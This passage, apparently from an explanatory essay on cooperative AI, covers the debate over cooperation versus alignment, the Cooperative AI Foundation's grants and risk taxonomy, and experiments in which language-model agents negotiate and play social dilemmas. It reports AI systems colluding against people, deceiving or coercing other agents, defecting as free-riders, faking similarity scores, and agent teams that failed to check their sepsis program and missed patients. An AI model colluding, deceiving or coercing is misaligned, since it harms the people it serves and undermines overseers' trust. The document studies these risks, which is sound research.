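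In an opinion drafted for his newsletter, Shah compared Critch's story with a similar one by Christiano. He thought each story required failures of both coordination and intent alignment, and would stop being plausible if either failure became much less severe. He guessed that, all else being equal, intent alignment was more useful than coordination for technical researchers to work on at the time, but he thought this mattered less than which topic a given researcher found more interesting. Because his guess concerns only technical research, it doesn't conflict with Christiano's preference for improving human institutions.

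### When cooperation does harm

Dafoe and colleagues raise a further objection themselves in a section of their 2020 paper. Cooperation benefits those who take part but sometimes harms everyone else. Cryptocurrencies and reputation systems help criminals trade on the dark web, and bidders at an auction can agree to keep the price down. The paper cites research suggesting that pricing algorithms may make it easier for companies to collude without communicating. Many useful institutions depend on people not cooperating, which is why schools forbid students to share answers in an exam.

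The skills needed for cooperation overlap with those needed for coercion. An agent that understands what someone needs also understands where they are vulnerable, and one that learns to recognise honest messages may learn to send convincing lies. Cooperation can depend on coercion, as when people sign a contract because a court will punish anyone who breaks it. Competition between groups has been one of the main forces behind cooperation within them. Exposing AI agents to such competition might therefore be a good way to teach them to cooperate, but it would probably also teach them to compete and coerce.

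The paper proposes looking for skills that help cooperation more than coercion. One candidate is "cheap talk", meaning messages that take no resources to send and bind nobody. An agent can ignore such messages if listening does it no good. Other candidates are trusted mediators, reputation systems, norms against lying, and hardware that can verify what an agent has observed. Commitments that several parties make together, such as contracts, may be safer than those an agent makes alone, which include most threats. The paper also suggests building test environments to measure how inclined AI agents are to coerce others.

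Cheap talk is safe largely because it is weak, and Fearon's analysis shows that it achieves little when one side gains by lying. Contracts reduce the danger of threats but do little about collusion, because they help cartels as well as legitimate partners. Dafoe and colleagues present most of these proposals as open questions.

Alignment researchers worry most about AI systems colluding against people. Clifton and colleagues mention this risk but leave it out of their analysis, though they say any overall judgment of cooperation research should consider it. The danger depends heavily on whether alignment succeeds. A faithful agent wouldn't join a plot against its own principal, though it might well join one against someone else's customers. If alignment fails, advances in cooperation could help misaligned systems act together, which is a reason not to let cooperation research get far ahead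 of alignment research.

### Models with several principals

Companies design their models to serve more than one principal, although the objection usually assumes that each agent serves only one. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Under the Spec, models should also show care, which includes attending to the circumstances of people affected by their actions and following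 relevant social norms.

A model that behaved like this would refuse some orders that a perfectly loyal agent would carry out. If Alice and Bob both used agents built on it, the agents would share the same limits, which might rule out the most destructive ways of fighting. But a ranking of OpenAI, developers and users settles disagreements between different ranks. Alice and Bob are both users, so it doesn't determine how their agents should divide a prize they both want. It also doesn't bind an agent from another company. If Alice's agent makes concessions for Bob's sake while Bob's agent serves only Bob, Alice has a reason to switch to a more ruthless product.

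The Spec is also a statement of intentions. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's warning that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of its new examples have answers too obvious to guide a model in difficult cases. Bargaining between two users with equally good claims would be one such case.

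The Effective Altruism Forum post mentioned in the first section goes much further and proposes aligning AI with society as a whole. AI systems would absorb a regularly updated set of shared values, which people would determine through democratic deliberation. People would also have to run any final procedure for settling conflicts, since those affected wouldn't accept a ruling from somebody else's AI. The post warns that if intent alignment comes first, anyone who already has a powerful AI loyal to them alone would be giving up power by agreeing to such a system. One reader objected that ordinary intentions already include an unspoken condition not to disrupt society. The author answered that many people do want to disrupt it.

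In *our approach to the model spec*, which predates the October update, OpenAI rejects one version of this idea. It calls benefiting humanity its own goal and says it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If OpenAI trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. The forum post's proposal would avoid this by taking the values from a democratic process, though someone would still have to translate the results into training. Different countries would also reach different results. An AI aligned with American society and one aligned with Chinese society would still serve two principals with conflicting interests, and would face the same problems of trust and commitment.

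### Where the sides part

Critch and Christiano agree on more than the length of their argument suggests. Critch described the danger as "failing to cooperate on alignment", and said that solving it would take skill at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano said that they broadly agreed, and that he would have put cooperation on a longer list of things that make alignment more likely to succeed.

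Critch and Shulman differ most over whether competition would undermine alignment even when people knew how to achieve it. In 2021 Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race to give up control over their technology until humanity died out, some time this century. He put the chance of a single AI system taking over the world at about 3% at most. Shulman thought that reasonably effective alignment of each AI with its principal would eliminate most of the risk, because honest AI advisers would warn the leaders of the great powers that they were about to die, and those leaders would have the motive and the power to prevent it. He accepted that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but thought they probably wouldn't.

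Shulman compared the situation to nuclear deterrence, in which a few governments have avoided a war that would destroy them all. But the slow drift Critch describes is more like climate change, where each step does little harm and no single moment forces anyone to act. Shulman's comparison also depends on power staying concentrated, and he said the situation could change if AI let small companies and countries match the superpowers' AI or weapons before the superpowers could stop them.

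The delegation argument depends on whether trustworthy AI that can design good bargaining methods will arrive before AI systems, or the people who run them, make irreversible commitments. If it does, Kosoy's plan could work and most research on cooperation can wait. Otherwise, that research has to start before anyone can be sure which parts will be needed.

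## The Cooperative AI Foundation's agenda and the experimental evidence

The Cooperative AI Foundation is a charity that funds research on cooperation. Dafoe and his co-authors announced it in their *Nature* comment in May 2021. According to the foundation, the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit, made an initial commitment of $15 million. The center is now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* page.

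The Cooperative AI Foundation gave its first grants mostly to theory and machine learning. It gave $500,000 to Vincent Conitzer for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that works on the game theory of advanced AI agents, and £166,370 to Jakob Foerster's laboratory at Oxford, which studies agents that anticipate, and may influence, how other agents learn. From 2023 it also funded work on language models, including a $450,000 project to measure how well they negotiate, deceive and model others. The foundation has also funded some alignment research, giving $233,264 to a Harvard project on how to align an AI system with a whole group of people.

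These are small sums by the standards of AI research. In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation held four application rounds and funded three proposals, for about £660,000 in total, according to its *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*.

### The 2025 taxonomy of risks

The foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* in February 2025. In it, Hammond and colleagues sort failures by what the agents want and what people want from them. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal. Conflict is the same failure among agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation where people don't want it, as between sellers who should be competing. They then list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

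| Risk factor | How it causes trouble |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Private information leads to miscoordination, deception or conflict |
| Network effects | A small change in some agents or their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group |
| Selection pressures | Training, and users' choices among agents, reward undesirable behaviour |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that keep adapting to one another create feedback loops |
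| Commitment and trust | Agents that can't make credible promises miss out on mutual gains |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | Interaction between agents creates new openings for attack |

Private information and weak commitment are Fearon's two explanations for war. The other five risk factors can cause harm even if all the agents have the same principal, so the taxonomy covers much more than conflict between principals.

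Hammond and colleagues return to the objection in a passage headed "Alignment is Not Enough". They use "alignment" in what they call its "thin" sense, which is close to intent alignment, rather than the "thick" sense, in which an aligned system does what is good. A system that helped its principal start a ruinous war could be aligned in the thin sense but hardly in the thick one.

Hammond and colleagues accept that alignment alone doesn't ensure safety, since criminals can misuse an aligned system and an incompetent one can do harm by accident. But they think alignment falls especially short when there are several agents. Capable, aligned agents can produce disastrous outcomes even when their objectives are almost the same, as in the delegation games described earlier. Nearly all AI safety research has nevertheless focused on a single system, often serving one person. They therefore want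 the field to put more effort into helping agents reach outcomes that benefit all their principals.

They also concede that agents can do less for principals who are badly at odds with each other. In such cases, it may be best not to deploy agents at all. They think these cases are fairly rare, and that well-meaning people often get drawn into conflicts nobody wanted. All this supports more work on cooperation but doesn't settle how much more. They admit that the safety of even a single advanced system is "far from solved".

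### What the foundation funds now

By 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation had made the objection part of its funding criteria. In *Research Grants 2025* (2025), it told applicants that the most important cooperation failures occur between agents with different objectives. It said it generally wouldn't consider projects on aligning one AI agent with one person, and was much less likely to rate work highly if it involved agents that share all their goals.

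The programme had eight research areas, according to a list Caltech made for its staff. The foundation gave high priority to two of them, measuring the capabilities that matter for cooperation and measuring the corresponding propensities, meaning what agents tend to do when they have a choice. The other six were incentives for AI agents to cooperate, AI that helps people cooperate, collusion, control of changing networks of agents, transparency, and security. Studying propensities goes beyond the 2020 paper, which took the agents' preferences as given.

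The Cooperative AI Foundation also gave its first early-career grant to Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, to develop ways to measure how well AI systems can coerce others. Dafoe and colleagues had asked for such tests in 2020.

The largest step since the founding came in June 2026, with a fund of up to $10 million. The foundation launched it together with Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA, with support from Google's charitable arm. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* names four areas:

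- sandboxes and testbeds, such as virtual marketplaces in which to try out agents;
- the science of agent networks, including how they fail and how collective abilities emerge;
- agent infrastructure, meaning the protocols for identity, reputation and commitment that agents use across platforms;
- oversight and control of agents already in use.

Individual grants can reach $1 million. The partners expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's home page listed none on 5 December.

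The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* explains that most groups of agents still work for a single operator, but that agents with different owners are beginning to meet on shared infrastructure. The fund's partners expect market forces to solve some of the resulting problems but not others. Critch gave a similar reason for working on bargaining between companies. He thought nobody had an incentive to fund that work. Google DeepMind's part in the fund suggests that at least one large developer sees a reason to support it.

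Only the area on infrastructure deals directly with commitment. An unstable network of agents would be dangerous even if all the owners agreed with each other, so the fund, like the 2025 taxonomy, covers much more than conflict between principals. The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in a job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), that even its understanding of what cooperative AI means "may need to evolve". *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) announced that Brigit Goebelbecker of the UK AI Security Institute got the job, starting in October 2026.

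### Teams that share a goal

Some of the clearest experimental results concern agents with one operator. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents, one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. It repeated the comparison for each of five Claude models from Anthropic.

In one task the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Reaching 95% meant catching 27 of them, which costs at least $1,445 per patient, while a budget of $1,000 per patient pays for only 14 treatments, enough for half the cases at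 best. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept for the sake of the budget.

Teams caught far fewer cases than single agents with some models and about as many with others. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview (the most capable model in the test), 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models did not always make worse teams. In a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

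In the sepsis task, teams did worse than single agents mainly because each agent kept to its own assignment. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix it when they did notice. These three differences accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. In the news task, they consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

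Having the agents review each other's code didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work, and one programmer became safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents. In the news task, it brought teams within a few points of single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

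This was miscoordination rather than conflict between principals, because all nine agents worked for the same operator towards the same goals. A team that caught fewer patients also spent less money, so the experiment measured a difference in how teams weighed the two goals. The remedy also needs an operator who can put one agent in charge, and nobody can appoint a safety lead over both Alice's agent and Bob's.

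### Negotiating with strangers

Hammond and colleagues expect large numbers of AI agents to act as people's personal assistants and representatives. If one person's agent buys something from another's, the two people want different prices.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that tested AI agents in negotiations of this sort. Twenty-five teams entered agents, which played characters in written scenarios run by an AI game master. Merchants haggled over prices, workers decided whether to join a strike, and village elders negotiated an alliance against raiders. The teams didn't know the final scenarios or the other players in advance.

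The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible score to the best. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple "rational agent" the organisers used for comparison, and the top agents differed from it mainly in persuasion.

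The agents failed largely because they lacked ability, and they got distracted or lost track of their goals. Some also made selfish decisions, but Smith and colleagues often trace these problems to the underlying language model. All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a small model with 9 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence of what agents could do in 2026. Several participants had also done much better on the practice scenarios, which suggests they had fitted their agents too closely to those scenarios. The contest didn't compare contracts, mediators or other ways of restoring cooperation.

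### Capable agents and bad incentives

Greater capability doesn't by itself make models cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 50,000 decisions from six language models playing four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the last both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, so the instruction stood in for one from a selfish principal.

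In one of the games, three players each have one point and can contribute it to a common pot. The pot grows by half and all three split it equally, so anyone who contributes a point gets only half a point back. If all three contribute, each ends up with 1.5 points, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. When the models played the four games once, with nothing to support cooperation, the recent ones almost always defected. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated, but it still kept its point about 80% of the time in the common-pot game.

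The incentives caused this behavior. A faithful agent of a selfish principal would have done the same, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma in the first section. Instructions to be kind can make models more cooperative, but only if the principal chooses to give them.

People who share real resources use them repeatedly and can talk to each other. The foundation has given Max Kleiman-Weiner at the University of Washington $293,574 to study how self-interested agents develop norms in such settings, using simulations such as GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation).

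Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules of their games in four ways but kept the models and their instructions the same. Their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma shows how each change works. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

With a *contract*, players agree in advance on payments that depend on what they do. If a lone defector has to pay the victim 2, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. With *mediation*, players can delegate their decision to a mediator with a published plan, such as cooperating if both players delegate and defecting if only one does. Players never do worse by delegating to this mediator than by playing alone.

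With *repetition*, the same two players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, so they play five rounds on average. Cooperating throughout earns an average of 10. Defecting in the first round against a partner who then never cooperates again earns an average of 7, with 3 from that round and 4 from the rest. With *reputation*, players get a new partner each round and see how that partner behaved before.

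In the results, 0 stands for the outcome when everyone defects and 1 for the outcome when everyone cooperates:

| Rules | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single round, nothing added | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with the records of earlier partners too | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
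| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

For the last column, the researchers simulated users who gradually switch to whichever models earn the most. The models themselves did not learn, but those that did badly lost their users. Under the original rules, selection removed GPT-4o, the one model that sometimes cooperated. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, selection favoured models that cooperate with each other. This bears on Christiano and Critch's argument about competition, because it suggests that competitive pressure can favour or eliminate cooperation, depending on the rules under which agents interact.

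Incentives can't explain why reputation did so badly. Tewolde and colleagues prove that selfish players can sustain cooperation under all four kinds of rules, although universal defection also remains stable. The models seem to have had trouble using the records. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, and more information made the results worse. In his blog post *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that a contract spells out how the incentives have changed, whereas a history has to be interpreted. He also warns that his team tested only one or two versions of each mechanism. The models could propose and vote on contracts and mediators, but they had no way to agree on how to judge a partner's record.

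Ability also mattered under mediation. GPT-4o scored 0.24, while the two Gemini versions scored about 0.86. GPT-4o sometimes recognised the best move but chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

These results partly support the idea that advanced AIs will be very good at cooperating, because better models benefited more from mediators and contracts. Without these mechanisms, greater ability may even reduce cooperation. Tewolde cites Li and Shirado (2025), who found that models trained for stronger reasoning cooperate less in social dilemmas, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models become free-riders in repeated public goods games.

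The average score can also be high when one side does badly. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues put this down to Claude sometimes being too nice. Someone who relied on Claude in these games would have done about half as well as someone who relied on Gemini, and might reasonably want a tougher agent.

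The two most successful mechanisms also depend on reliable enforcement. The experiment carried out every contract automatically, and the mediator always kept to its plan. Customers of the same online marketplace might have similar enforcement, but rival states often don't. Repeated interaction needs no enforcer, but it can't deter an attack that would end the conflict permanently.

Tewolde and his colleagues have since tried a method that doesn't depend on enforcement. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, they told each agent how similar its decisions tend to be to its partner's. An agent that expects its partner to choose as it does has a reason to cooperate. Cooperation generally rose with the reported similarity score, but it made little difference whether the score came from relevant tests or was arbitrary. A dishonest agent might therefore be able to win cooperation by faking a high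 score.
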